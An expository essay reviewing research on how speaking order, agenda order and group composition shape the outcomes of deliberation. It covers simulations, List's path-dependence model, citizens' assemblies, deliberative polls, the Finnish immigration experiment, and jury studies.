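Many deliberations are about what to do, so their members may exchange preferences instead of estimates. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy (2024) simulated groups of 3 to 99 people who each began with a random ranking of three options, with ties allowed. After each announcement, listeners moved to a ranking between their own and the speaker's. How far they moved depended on the speaker's social weight, a number from 0 to 1 that was the same for all listeners. After up to five rounds of discussion, a majority vote on each pair of options determined the group's ranking.

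The main measure was the distance between a person's original ranking and the group's final one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The comparison with other influences came out as follows:

| Influence | Comparison | Average reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking order | Speaking first instead of later | 21.7 points |
| Social weight | Having the highest weight in the group | 2.4 points |
| Social weight | Moving from the lowest possible weight to the highest | 1.9 points |
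| Popularity of the first speaker's ranking | Everyone shares it instead of no one | 21.2 points, for all members |
| Similarity of the group's rankings | An increase of one standard deviation | 0.9 points, for all members |

The popularity figure is almost as large as the one for speaking first, but it compares extremes that almost never occur when people start with random rankings. On average, about 8 per cent of members shared the first speaker's ranking, and ordinary variation in that share changed the distance by less than one point. The last two rows also measure how close the result was to everyone's original ranking, so they don't show an advantage for one person over another.

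The advantage faded quickly with position. In groups of 51, the advantage over speaking last was 10.5 points for speaking second, 4.8 for third and 1.5 for fourth, and position made no difference after that. Rafiee Rad and colleagues explain this by the fact that only the first person announces an original ranking, since everyone else has already moved towards earlier speakers. For the same reason, they doubt that changing the order in later rounds would help much.

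Social weight mattered more in some circumstances than it did on average. In groups of three, the person with the highest weight had more influence than the first speaker. In groups of 23 or more, when the first speaker also had the highest weight, the group always adopted that speaker's original ranking. First speakers with almost no weight had no advantage.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how readily people defer. When Rafiee Rad and colleagues allowed listeners to give a speaker no more weight than they gave themselves, the advantage of speaking first fell from 21.7 points to 4.7. The researchers describe their simulated people as fully rational because each change of ranking is as small as possible given the speaker's weight. But the model takes their willingness to move as given, and they move again each time they hear an opinion that already reflects the first speaker's.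 The simulations therefore show that polite, attentive people can produce a large bias by adjusting after every speech, but not that people who kept track of their evidence would.

Anchoring on the first speaker can make a group's preferences more coherent. A majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no clear winner. Rafiee Rad and colleagues found that when anchoring was stronger, preferences tended to be closer to a pattern that rules out such cycles. A group might therefore reach a usable decision partly because its members followed whoever spoke first.

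### Does the result depend on how people change their minds?

In *Anchoring in deliberations of structured groups*, Leyva Galano (2024) tried to avoid choosing a particular rule for how people change their minds by giving a random probability to every combination of opinions the group could hold after each speech. The only restriction on these combinations is that speakers keep their own opinion while speaking. The debate ends as soon as everyone agrees. With three speakers, two possible opinions and one round, the chance that everyone adopts the first speaker's opinion is on average 0.20 higher than the chance that everyone adopts the other one.

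Most of this advantage comes from the first speech. After it, the two listeners can hold four combinations of opinions, each with an average probability of 1/4. In one of them, both listeners agree with the speaker and the debate ends. The other opinion can't win yet because the speaker doesn't hold it, so the advantage after one speech is 1/4. The second speech reduces it by 1/16 and the third adds 1/64, which leaves 13/64.

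Leyva Galano also proves that, as the number of possible opinions grows, a debate chosen at random becomes almost certain to favour the first speaker over any other given speaker. But the average advantage can be tiny. The same formula gives about 0.002 for ten speakers and two opinions. Because the result assumes so little about how people respond, it covers many kinds of debate but can't show how much order would matter among people who reason well.

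Neither Hartmann and Rafiee Rad nor Leyva Galano found established empirical evidence of this effect in real deliberations. Its size still has to be measured in experiments with people or with groups of language models.

### What giving reasons can repair

In *Group Deliberation and Evidential Dependency*, Engel responds to worries like Goodin's by arguing that deliberation already includes a remedy, because participants are supposed to give reasons. Engel uses a formal model to argue that path dependence occurs only if participants fail to communicate the reasons for their conclusions at each stage.

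This reply works well at Goodin's table. The third person would say, "My own information favours 'true', but I have heard two pieces that favour 'false'." The fourth person would then know all three pieces and could add their own. With eight pieces for "true" and four for "false", everyone would end up with odds of 16 to 1 in favour of "true", whatever the speaking order.

The condition is harder to meet than it may seem. People usually defend their conclusions, but the third person must also report evidence against theirs. Listeners must recognise a repeated reason, even in different words, and not count it twice. Anyone with something to add must say it even if the question seems settled. A group doesn't meet the condition if it runs out of time or if its last members say only that they agree.

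Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model can't test Engel's reply because it leaves out the content of reasons. The reasons its members give only help listeners judge how reliable the speaker is. Rafiee Rad and colleagues conjecture that anchoring would survive in a model that included this content, since the earliest reasons might carry more weight. Listeners who keep a list of distinct reasons and judge them together would escape the effect, but those who adjust their view after each reason, as in Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, might not. Even when members share their reasons in full, the order in which the group settles linked questions can by itself change its answer.

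### When the question is about values

Engel's reply is strongest when each reason is evidence about a shared fact. An inspection report makes it more or less likely that a bridge is safe, so it has a weight in the Bayesian sense. But when a town is deciding whether to close a street to cars, its residents may accept the same figures on accidents and shop takings and still disagree about how much each should count.

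Some value questions may also have a correct answer, in which case reasons could be evidence for it. Rafiee Rad and colleagues distinguish questions that have a standard of correctness independent of the procedure from questions that don't. If there is such a standard, anchoring might even help, provided the group recognises its experts and lets them speak first. Otherwise, the value of deliberation lies in fair and equal participation, and it is unfair for someone to have more influence just because they spoke first. That advantage also gives people an incentive to manipulate the speaking order.

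Disagreement about values doesn't by itself make order matter. If each resident gives every reason a fixed weight and adds up the weights, their own conclusion will be the same whatever order they hear the reasons in. The residents may never agree, but they would divide the same way each time they discussed the same reasons.

Order does matter if hearing one reason changes how much weight a person gives another. Suppose a resident who considered each reason alone would count road safety as 2 points for the road closure and lost trade as 2 points against it. If the resident hears about safety first, they see the issue as one of protecting children and halve the weight of lost trade, leaving 1 point in favour. If they hear about the shops first, they see the issue as one of protecting livelihoods and halve the weight of safety, leaving 1 point against. The conclusion depends on the order even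 though nobody has hidden or forgotten a reason.

A Bayesian could reply that this resident is making a mistake, because a connection between two reasons should have the same effect in either order, as it did with the eyewitness and the neighbour. But to avoid this mistake, the resident would need to know before the discussion how much each reason should count in light of the other. Pettigrew and Weisberg acknowledge that people may lack the prior opinions that Bayes' rule requires, even on factual questions. On an unfamiliar question of value, people may be deliberating to form those opinions.

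Weisberg (2009), in *Commutativity or Holism?*, finds a related conflict in the theory of evidence. Weisberg argues that neither the basic form of Bayes' rule nor Jeffrey's rule can make order irrelevant while respecting holism, the view that what an experience supports always depends on a person's background assumptions. This argument is about learning facts about the world, so it applies to values only by analogy. Gardiner likewise allows that order may legitimately matter when one piece of evidence changes how someone should interpret the next. If moral reasons often work that way, people could give all their reasons at every stage and still reach conclusions that depend on the order in which the reasons came up. Reconsidering both reasons at the end would help the resident only if they could set aside how the first reason made them see the issue.

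## Does the order in which questions are settled fix the answer?

Suppose the members of a group have heard every argument and their views are fixed. The order in which they speak no longer matters, because it affects the result by changing what people believe. But the order in which they vote can still matter if they have several linked questions to answer and treat each answer as final.

### Three people and three linked questions

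Three residents vote on three statements to decide whether their town should close a street to cars. Statement p is that the traffic is dangerous, statement q is that the town should close the street, and the third statement is "if p then q".

| Resident | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

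Each resident's views are consistent. Omar thinks the traffic is dangerous but would deal with it another way, and Lena thinks danger would justify closing the street but doesn't think the traffic is dangerous. The majority's views are inconsistent, because most residents accept that the traffic is dangerous and most accept that danger would justify closing the street, yet most oppose closing it.

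If the residents vote on p and "if p then q" first, they accept both by two votes to one and must then close the street, which two of them oppose. If they vote on q first, they reject it and must later give up one of the other two majority views. In all six orders, the group overrules the majority on whichever statement comes last. The group ends up with Ruth's views on all three statements if q comes last, Omar's if "if p then q" does, and Lena's if p does. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose which resident's views the group adopts.

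### When order cannot matter

The philosopher Christian List built a general model of such cases in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004). A person or group considers statements one at a time. If earlier decisions already imply an answer, they adopt it. Otherwise, they follow their own inclination or the group's vote. An earlier working paper with the same title (List 2002) proves that different orders can lead to contradictory answers if and only if the statements the person or group is inclined to accept can't all be true together.

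This can happen to one person thinking alone. In List's example, someone believes that young people should be free to plan their own lives after school, and that this freedom rules out compulsory national service. The same person believes that national service reduces youth crime, and that this would justify it. They reject national service if they start from freedom and accept it if they start from crime, and every step is logically valid either way. Gold and List (2004) use the same model in *Framing as Path Dependence* to explain why the way a choice is presented can change what a person chooses.

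A person who holds consistent views and accepts everything they imply will reach the same answers whatever order the questions are settled in, but a group of such people may not, as the three residents show. List considers voting rules that decide each statement by the votes on that statement alone, treat all statements and all members alike, and always give an answer. Under any such rule, the order changes the result for some combinations of consistent individual views.

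List describes several ways out, each with a cost:

- If a group accepts only what its members unanimously accept, order can't matter, but the group may leave many questions unanswered.
- If one person decides everything and has consistent views, order can't matter, but no one else's views count.
- A large enough majority requirement prevents contradictory results. With three statements, each needs more than two-thirds of the votes. Fewer than a third of the members then reject any one of the accepted statements, so at least one member accepts them all, and that member's views are consistent. With ten statements, the threshold rises to more than 90 per cent. Order can still affect whether the group adopts a statement or leaves it open.
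- Order can't matter under ordinary majority voting if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every statement, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The person in the middle is then in the majority on every statement, so the majority's views are as consistent as that person's.

The three residents can't form such a line. Each is alone in their view of one statement, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

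This problem can arise even when every member of a group opposes the outcome. In another of List's examples, a three-member government considers spending more on education, health and defence. All three members agree that the government could afford any two of these increases without raising taxes, but not all three. A different pair of members supports each increase, and nobody wants higher taxes. If the government rules out a tax rise first and then considers the three increases in that order, it rejects the defence increase. If it votes on spending first, it accepts all three increases and has to impose a tax rise that every member opposes.

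Members who know the order can also gain by voting dishonestly. When the tax vote comes first, a member who cares most about defence can vote against a health increase they support to leave room for defence. List proves that, under majority voting, no single member can gain this way if the order can't change the result.

The model applies to groups that keep to their earlier decisions, which List finds most plausible when the law requires it or when a reversal would be too expensive or too damaging to the group's credibility. A citizens' assembly could reopen its earlier votes, but unless someone changes their mind, the residents still have to choose which of their three majority views to reject. They may have a good reason for that choice. A court, for example, might decide the reasons before the verdict as a matter of principle. The order then reflects the group's view of good reasoning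 rather than chance, although another group could reasonably hold a different view.

### The agenda in British Columbia

Organisers of real mini-publics decide which questions come first and which never come up. Lang (2008), in *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums*, describes three ways an agenda can influence a result. It can exclude a problem from discussion. It can leave out possible solutions, as when citizens must close a budget gap with spending cuts and may not consider higher taxes. Its procedure for reaching a decision can favour some results over others.

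Amy Lang spent 18 months observing the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, which met in 2004, and interviewed about a third of its 160 members. *But Is It for Real?* (Lang 2007) describes who made the main choices. The provincial government limited the assembly to how votes become seats. Members could keep the existing system or recommend one alternative, which would go to a referendum. Two political scientists on the staff wrote and taught the course on electoral systems. The chair, Jack Blaney, proposed 15 rules of procedure and avoided a formal rulebook, so he often had to judge what was reasonable and when the members had reached consensus. Most of the members Lang interviewed were comfortable with these decisions.

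The members agreed on rules for working together, chose the criteria for a good electoral system and made the final recommendation. Lang argues that they reframed the issue and drew on their own experience as voters. They recommended the single transferable vote, although several expert panels in Canada had favoured a different system. This is good evidence that expert opinion did not simply determine the result.

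The sequence probably still narrowed the options. Members spent the first three months learning from experts. According to the ACE Project, an online resource on elections, the assembly then published its preliminary conclusions, and about 3,000 people attended some 50 public hearings. The public spoke after members had begun to form a view. French (2012) explains in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies* that in the last phase members had to define their criteria and weigh the competing systems against each other. Agreeing on criteria early makes some conclusions hard to reach later, just as voting first on p and "if p then q" constrains a later vote on q. Someone who began by picking a favourite system might have chosen different criteria to defend it.

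How much influence the teachers had is uncertain. French quotes a later book in which Patrick Fournier and others found no perceptible bias in how the staff presented the options but thought it "hard to believe that the experts had no influence at all". Kenneth Carty, who co-wrote the book, was one of the two political scientists who had taught the course, so this was partly a judgment on Carty's own work. The assembly was held only once and followed one sequence, so Lang's observations can show who made each choice but not what would have happened under a different agenda.

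### Climate assemblies and the size of the question

Climate change involves many more linked decisions than electoral reform does. *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* (Elstub, Carrick and colleagues, 2021) examines Climate Assembly UK, which brought together 108 people over six weekends in 2020. Six parliamentary committees asked the assembly how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, not whether it should. The committees also listed the topics to cover and the ones to drop if time ran short, such as freight transport and emissions from imported goods.

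To cover so much, the organisers randomly divided the members into three groups for most of the second weekend and all of the third. One group considered travel, another the home, and another shopping, food and land use. Each group voted alone on some of its recommendations, so about 36 people decided these for the whole assembly. Elstub and colleagues found that the groups couldn't coordinate their recommendations, because members considering travel didn't know what those considering shopping were deciding. List's model assumes that a group checks each new decision against its earlier ones, and these groups had little chance to do this.

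Experts also wrote many of the options. For shopping, members voted on three possible futures: one emphasised efficiency, one repairing and sharing, and one using less. One member refused to take part in the first vote because members had not helped develop the options. After the first weekend, when the whole assembly agreed on general principles, 77 per cent of those surveyed felt they had influenced the decisions at least quite a lot. After the third weekend, only 29 per cent did. Agreement with the decisions fell less, from 82 to 73 per cent, and the change in average agreement could be due to chance. Members evidently noticed their loss of control, but most still endorsed the results.

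Elstub and colleagues recommend that the commissioning body set a broad topic and that members choose their priorities within it once they have learned the basics. Members of Climate Assembly UK added some topics, including the recovery from Covid-19. However, if members set the agenda, they have to decide how to choose it, and the order of those decisions could also affect the outcome.

Climate assemblies' agendas vary widely between countries. Finland's assembly assessed 14 proposals the government had already written, while France's had great freedom to develop its own and proposed making ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a crime (Pfeffer, 2024, *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*). Pfeffer interviewed 14 people who had organised, commissioned, studied or advised such assemblies. They expected narrow agendas to produce more detailed proposals that governments are more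 likely to adopt, and wide ones to leave more room for unconventional ideas. Although these are informed opinions rather than measurements, they suggest that narrowing the agenda to save time also makes some outcomes less likely.

### A randomised test in New Haven

None of these studies compares the same assembly under two agendas. The closest test is a deliberative poll held in March 2002 for New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns. Farrar, Fishkin, List and colleagues describe it in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010). Participants considered whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses.

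The researchers randomly assigned 132 participants to 16 small groups and randomly chose the order of topics for each group. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue-sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. On Sunday morning everyone discussed both topics. Participants gave their opinions in an initial telephone interview, after the first session and at the end.

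A draft of the paper gives the average opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. On the airport, 1 means strong support for expanding passenger service and strong opposition to ending it. On revenue, 1 means strong support for sharing it voluntarily and strong opposition to leaving each town in full control.

| Topic | Discussed first | Before | After the first session | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport expansion | Airport | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
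| Airport expansion | Revenue-sharing | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Revenue-sharing | Airport | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Revenue-sharing | Revenue-sharing | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Across all participants, opinion moved 0.11 away from airport expansion and 0.36 towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. Support for these forms of sharing also rose by 0.22 relative to compulsory sharing.

The comparison after the first session shows that discussion caused much of the change on revenue. People who had just discussed revenue moved 0.31 towards sharing, while people who had discussed the airport hardly moved. A poll that ended at Saturday lunchtime would have found support for sharing in one half of the room and for local control in the other. The difference between the two halves on the airport at that point could easily be due to chance.

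Farrar and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much people had thought about each topic beforehand. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had published 74 articles on airport expansion but mentioned revenue-sharing only seven times. The published paper also reports that, across seven deliberative polls, average opinions changed less when participants knew more at the start (correlation −0.61). This fits the analogy with the Pólya urn, in which each draw matters less when the urn already contains many balls.

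The important comparison for path dependence is at the end of the weekend, when everyone had discussed both topics. Random assignment makes that comparison possible, but Farrar and colleagues don't report a test of it. They used the design mainly to find out whether discussion changed opinions, and the midpoint comparison is clearer for that purpose.

In their figures, people who discussed the airport first moved 0.16 away from expansion, compared with 0.05 for the others. On revenue-sharing versus local control, those who discussed the airport first moved 0.31 and the others moved 0.40. A rough check using the standard errors in the draft suggests that both differences could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a lasting order effect of about 0.3 on opinions about the airport, which is nearly three times the overall change in those opinions.

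Both orders led to the same favourite on revenue-sharing. In each half of the participants, the option that would beat every other in a majority vote changed from state incentives for sharing to voluntary agreements between towns, and it changed while that half was discussing the topic. This is modest evidence that people reach the same conclusion in either order. The order may have had a lasting effect on knowledge. Participants who discussed revenue-sharing first answered 67 per cent of the final questions on it correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the others, but there were only two questions.

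The experiment also doesn't test List's model. Opinions on the airport imply little about opinions on tax revenue, and nobody had to treat Saturday morning's conclusions as binding in the afternoon. A test would need closely linked questions and a vote on each before the group moved on to the next.

### Why a shared dimension limits agenda power

The New Haven researchers also examined a pattern of preferences that reduces the power of whoever sets the agenda. To see that power, suppose voters can expand the airport, maintain it, or end its passenger service. A third rank the options expand, maintain, end; a third rank them maintain, end, expand; and a third rank them end, expand, maintain. Two-thirds then prefer expanding to maintaining, two-thirds prefer maintaining to ending, and two-thirds prefer ending to expanding. If the group compares two options and then puts the winner against the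 third, whichever option enters last wins.

This cycle disappears if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options fit on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. With "maintain" between "end" and "expand", the last third of voters don't have single-peaked preferences because they prefer both extremes to the middle. If they ranked the options end, maintain, expand instead, "maintain" would beat each of the others by two to one and would win in any order of voting.

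Farrar and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line. Over the weekend, this share rose from 52 to 80 per cent on revenue-sharing and from 77 to 81 per cent on the airport. Any set of strict rankings would score at least 67 per cent with the three airport options and 33 per cent with the four revenue options, but the rise on revenue-sharing was still large. By midday on Saturday, the share on that issue had risen from 47 to 78 per cent among participants who had discussed it, and only from 56 to 63 per cent among the others.

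List's *Two Concepts of Agreement* distinguishes agreement on an answer from "meta-level" agreement, here meaning agreement on what the dispute is about. People who agree at the meta-level can still want different things. Deliberation seems to encourage meta-level agreement, and that is enough to make majority cycles unlikely. Such agreement resembles the arrangement of members along a line that makes the order of questions irrelevant in List's model, but the New Haven researchers measured rankings of options, not votes on linked statements.

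How participants order the options may depend on the organisers. Farrar and colleagues suggest that participants might work out a natural ordering for themselves, influence one another's thinking, or adopt the ordering that political elites use. In the last case, a briefing that presents revenue-sharing as a choice between more and less local control could limit the effect of voting order, while also encouraging people to see the question in those terms. A briefing about fairness between rich and poor towns might lead them to order the options differently.

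The protection also weakens when someone can propose new options during the process. Suppose three people divide £100 by majority vote, and one of them makes all the proposals. They start with £34 for the proposer and £33 for each of the others. The proposer first suggests £66 for themselves, £34 for the second person and nothing for the third. The second person agrees because they gain £1. The proposer then suggests £99 for themselves, nothing for the second person and £1 for the third, who agrees for the same reason.

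In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) prove that foresight alone does not protect voters, though it might be expected to make them refuse the first offer. In their model of a legislature, an agenda setter who can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote always gets their favourite outcome, whatever the starting policy, if the range of possible policies is rich enough, as it is when dividing money. The New Haven participants ranked a short, fixed list of options, which gave the organisers much less room to steer the result after discussion had begun.

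## Does it matter who is in the group at the start?

Organisers can reuse the same briefing, agenda and speaking order whenever they run a deliberation, but they need new people each time. A random draw determines who is in the group together. If the group's starting composition affects where it ends up, the outcome depends partly on that draw.

Group polarization is the best-known reason to expect a group's initial membership to matter. It occurs when a group's average opinion becomes more extreme in the direction it already leaned. A group whose average moves from 0.6 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 has polarized, even if its members now agree more closely with one another. In politics, "polarization" usually means that the public splits into opposing camps. Group polarization could cause such a split if people mostly talk to others who share their views.

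### Like-minded groups in Colorado

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in which 63 citizens of Colorado met in groups to discuss civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and global warming. People from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, met separately from people from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Afterward, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

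Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) also report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that opinions on each side became more alike, and that both changes appeared even in anonymous statements. Participants apparently believed what they said and weren't just trying to please the rest of their group.

Discussing the same three questions therefore moved two sets of people further apart. But the experiment can't show how much of this was due to who was in each group, because liberals talked only with liberals and conservatives only with conservatives. Nobody knows where a Boulder resident would have ended up in a mixed group. To find out, researchers have to place similar people in different groups.

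### Two explanations of group polarization

One explanation is that like-minded people mostly bring arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose there are five arguments for a proposal and five against, all equally strong. Each of six supporters knows three arguments in favour and one against, so each leans towards the proposal by two arguments. They all know the same argument against, but between them they know all five in favour. Once they have shared what they know, each knows five arguments in favour and one against, and leans by four. If six opponents with the opposite knowledge joined the discussion, all twelve people would learn all ten arguments and lean neither way.

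Engel's remedy for the effect of speaking order is for participants to give their reasons at every stage. Nobody in this example hides a reason or counts one twice, so the remedy doesn't remove the effect of composition. People can't share an argument that no one in the group knows. The supporters could partly correct for this if they remembered that people who favour a proposal tend to know more arguments for it.

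The other explanation is that people want their group's approval, so they compare their views with those of other members and adjust. If everyone simply moved towards the average, their views would become more alike but the average would stay the same. The average can shift if people want to be slightly ahead of the group in the direction it admires. It can also shift if members with weak opinions do most of the adjusting, a possibility that *Deliberative Distortions?* raises. Suppose three undecided members stand at 0.5 and three others at 0.9, which makes the average 0.7. If only the undecided members move to 0.7, the new average is 0.8.

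Both processes can operate at once, and social pressure can make the pool of arguments even more lopsided by keeping some members quiet. Sunstein (2000) quotes the psychologist Patricia Wallace, who writes that as a group polarises, its members become more reluctant to mention information that contradicts the emerging consensus. *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) describes a similar "spiral of silence", in which people who think their views are unpopular keep quiet for fear of isolation.

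A 1984 mock-jury experiment supports the first explanation. Garold Stasser and other psychologists formed juries with a two-thirds majority for one verdict, and in some of them two members of the majority argued for the opposite verdict. Jurors' changes of opinion followed the number of arguments for each verdict, not the number of people who had favoured it at the start. *Jury Decision Making*, a review of 206 studies by Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), describes the experiment.

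If groups polarize mainly because of the arguments members hear, organisers should be able to limit polarization with a briefing that supplies the missing ones. If they polarize mainly because members compare their positions with each other's, keeping those positions private should help more.

### Random groups in deliberative polls

Random assignment tests the effect of group composition more cleanly than the Colorado experiment did, because similar people are placed in different groups by chance. *Does Discussion Group Composition Affect Policy Preferences?* (Farrar, Green and colleagues, 2009) reports three such experiments within deliberative polls in 2004 and 2005. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, the experiments involved 3,128 people from 25 US states in 330 groups.

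In the first experiment, 721 people read a briefing and joined groups of 6 to 13. They discussed economics or national security in the morning and the other topic in the afternoon, then questioned a balanced panel of experts and answered a final questionnaire. The other two experiments also varied group size and whether members learned each other's survey answers.

The group's opinion affected individuals' opinions on only 4 of 34 questions. Even those four results are weak evidence, because if each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the questions were independent, at least four false alarms would occur about 9 per cent of the time. Neither group size nor publicising people's answers made a difference.

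However, random assignment rarely produces groups as one-sided as those in Colorado. If the public is evenly divided on a question, a random group of ten will all be on the same side only about once in 512 draws. The experiments therefore show that ordinary variation in composition had little effect, which is what matters for most deliberative polls, but they provide little evidence about groups of like-minded people.

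A large event in 2010 led to a different conclusion. The organisation AmericaSpeaks brought together nearly 3,000 people in 19 cities on one day to discuss the US budget deficit. Organisers seated them at random at 339 tables, typically of ten, each with a moderator and balanced reading material. Before and after the discussion, participants rated six proposals, including higher taxes on the rich and cuts to defence. Researchers used the ratings of the four proposals with a clear left–right character to estimate each person's position on a single scale.

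The more conservative the other people at their table were, the further a person moved in a conservative direction, and the same was true in the liberal direction. The effect was large, and similar for liberals, moderates and conservatives. People at the same table also tended to change their minds together on particular proposals, beyond what their movement on the left–right scale explained.

Who is in a group can affect where its members end up even without group polarization. The researchers found no sign of polarization, because conservatives did not respond more strongly than others to conservative company, nor liberals to liberal company. But a moderate who sat with seven conservatives and two liberals would, on average, end up more conservative than one who sat with two conservatives and seven liberals.

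It is unclear why this event showed an effect that the earlier experiments mostly did not. The budget researchers may have detected an effect the others missed because they based their estimate on several answers, which makes it less noisy than one based on a single answer. The earlier participants also questioned experts between their group discussions and the final questionnaire, which could have weakened the influence of their groups.

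### What an average of zero can hide

The largest collection of evidence from deliberative polls is the 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue in *Deliberative Distortions?*. The study places opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and measures three kinds of change:

- Homogenization is the fall in the standard deviation of the members' opinions, which measures how spread out they are.
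- Polarization is the movement of the group's average away from 0.5 on the side where it started. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 scores 0.1, and so does one that goes from 0.4 to 0.3. A group that moves the other way has a negative score.
- Domination is the movement of the group's average towards the starting opinion of its socially advantaged members, such as men or people with more education.

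The study's main worry is that such changes could take people away from the opinions they would hold with unlimited information and thought. On average, the changes were tiny:

| Measure | Average score | Share of pairs with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
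| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by members with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

The polarization score means that groups moved slightly towards the middle. If five people in a group of 20 each moved by 0.1 in that direction, the change would be larger. Better-educated and less educated members also moved towards each other's starting opinions, the better-educated by 0.057 and the less educated by 0.023.

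*Deliberative Distortions?* interprets these results as a sign that participants weighed the arguments, since social pressure should produce homogenization, polarization and domination in most groups. The results are good evidence that deliberation doesn't generally push groups to extremes, but weaker evidence that particular groups end up in the same place, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

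Suppose 100 groups start at 0.6. Fifty end at 0.75 and fifty at 0.45. The average polarization score is zero and half the groups have polarized, but the two halves have finished on opposite sides of the neutral point.

The groups in these polls moved more than their average polarization score suggests. Across all the pairs, the group's average opinion moved by 0.092 in one direction or the other, about four times the size of that score. Part of this movement was shared by all the groups in a poll, and part was chance. Individuals changed their answers by 0.203 on average. Even if those changes had been independent and had no common direction, they would have moved the average of a group of 15 by about 0.05. The rest could include lasting differences between groups, but the study doesn't establish what explains the variation.

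In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) look for changes in opinion that averages don't show. Suppose three people start at 2, 5 and 8 on a scale of support from 0 to 10. If they move to 4, 5 and 6 respectively, they come closer together but keep their order. If they move to 6, 5 and 4 instead, the group has the same average and spread, but the person who was least supportive is now the most supportive. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling "opinion mixing" and measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps their place in the order and falls as more pairs of people swap.

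Goyal and colleagues studied two online deliberative polls held with the technology company Meta, one on the metaverse in 2022 with 6,342 people and one on generative AI in 2023 with 1,529. Opinions mixed more among participants than among control groups on 97 per cent of the questions in the first poll and 93 per cent in the second. The spread of opinion in the control groups consistently narrowed between surveys, but among participants it narrowed on some issues and widened on others. This fits a review of eighty papers that Goyal and colleagues cite, in which roughly as many papers reported more polarization after deliberation as reported less.

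Mixing may mean that individuals reconsidered their views on the merits, as Goyal and colleagues suggest. But it would also occur if each small group pulled its members in a different direction. A third event, with 617 participants in 116 groups, gives some support to this. When people in a group expressed more support for a proposal, the group's opinion moved further in favour of it, even among members who hadn't spoken on the topic. The link was stronger when speakers justified their positions well, but not when they introduced new points. Nobody randomly assigned what people said, so the link may not be causal. If it is, groups with different members could move in different directions because their members say different things.

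### The same opinions in different company

Grönlund and colleagues ran an experiment in Finland that combined like-minded groups, as in the Colorado study, with the methods of a mini-public. They surveyed people around the city of Turku about immigration, using 14 questions with a total score from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive). They excluded people with moderate views and randomly assigned the rest to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group that only answered surveys.

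In spring 2012, 207 people took part, in 26 groups of about eight. They heard a short factual briefing, then talked for about three hours with a trained moderator. Written rules asked them to respect other opinions and justify their own. Average scores changed as follows:

| Starting view | Group | Before | After | Change | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | Like-minded | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | 6.15 |
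| Restrictive | Mixed | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | 6.32 |
| Restrictive | Control | 4.21 | 4.70 | +0.50 | – |
| Permissive | Like-minded | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | 10.60 |
| Permissive | Mixed | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | 10.04 |
| Permissive | Control | 10.06 | 9.55 | −0.51 | – |

Restrictive people who talked only with each other became more permissive, the opposite of group polarization. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that the rules of deliberation can restrain polarization. But both camps in the control group moved towards the middle without any discussion, which complicates this conclusion. The researchers think the surveys prompted people to reflect. It is also likely that some people gave extreme answers partly by chance the first time, and more typical ones the second time.

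Subtracting the control group's changes alters the result. In like-minded groups, restrictive people moved only 0.17 in the permissive direction, while permissive people moved 0.80. The permissive groups therefore polarised relative to the control group, and the restrictive groups hardly moved.

The mix of opinions in a group affected people on both sides. Restrictive people moved 1.13 points further in mixed groups than in like-minded ones, and permissive people moved 0.35 points less far in the permissive direction. Having even one immigrant in the group may also have made a difference. Restrictive participants in such groups became more permissive, after the researchers controlled for whether the group was mixed.

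The effect on where people ended up is less certain. By chance, restrictive people in mixed groups started 0.73 points lower than those in like-minded groups. Those in mixed groups were 0.39 points higher after the discussion and 0.17 points higher three weeks later, but neither of these later differences was statistically significant. Restrictive people in like-minded groups had kept moving in the permissive direction after they went home. Among permissive people, those in like-minded groups finished 0.83 points above those in mixed groups, but had started 0.48 points above them. The people with the most restrictive views were the least likely to turn up, so the experiment may understate how strongly such groups resist change.

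### When the group must reach a verdict

Participants in all these studies could leave with their own opinions, but jurors have to agree, or at least reach a large enough majority. In the 1960s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 American trials and reconstructed the juries' first ballots. As Devine and colleagues report, the side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90 per cent of the time, and many later studies found the same pattern.

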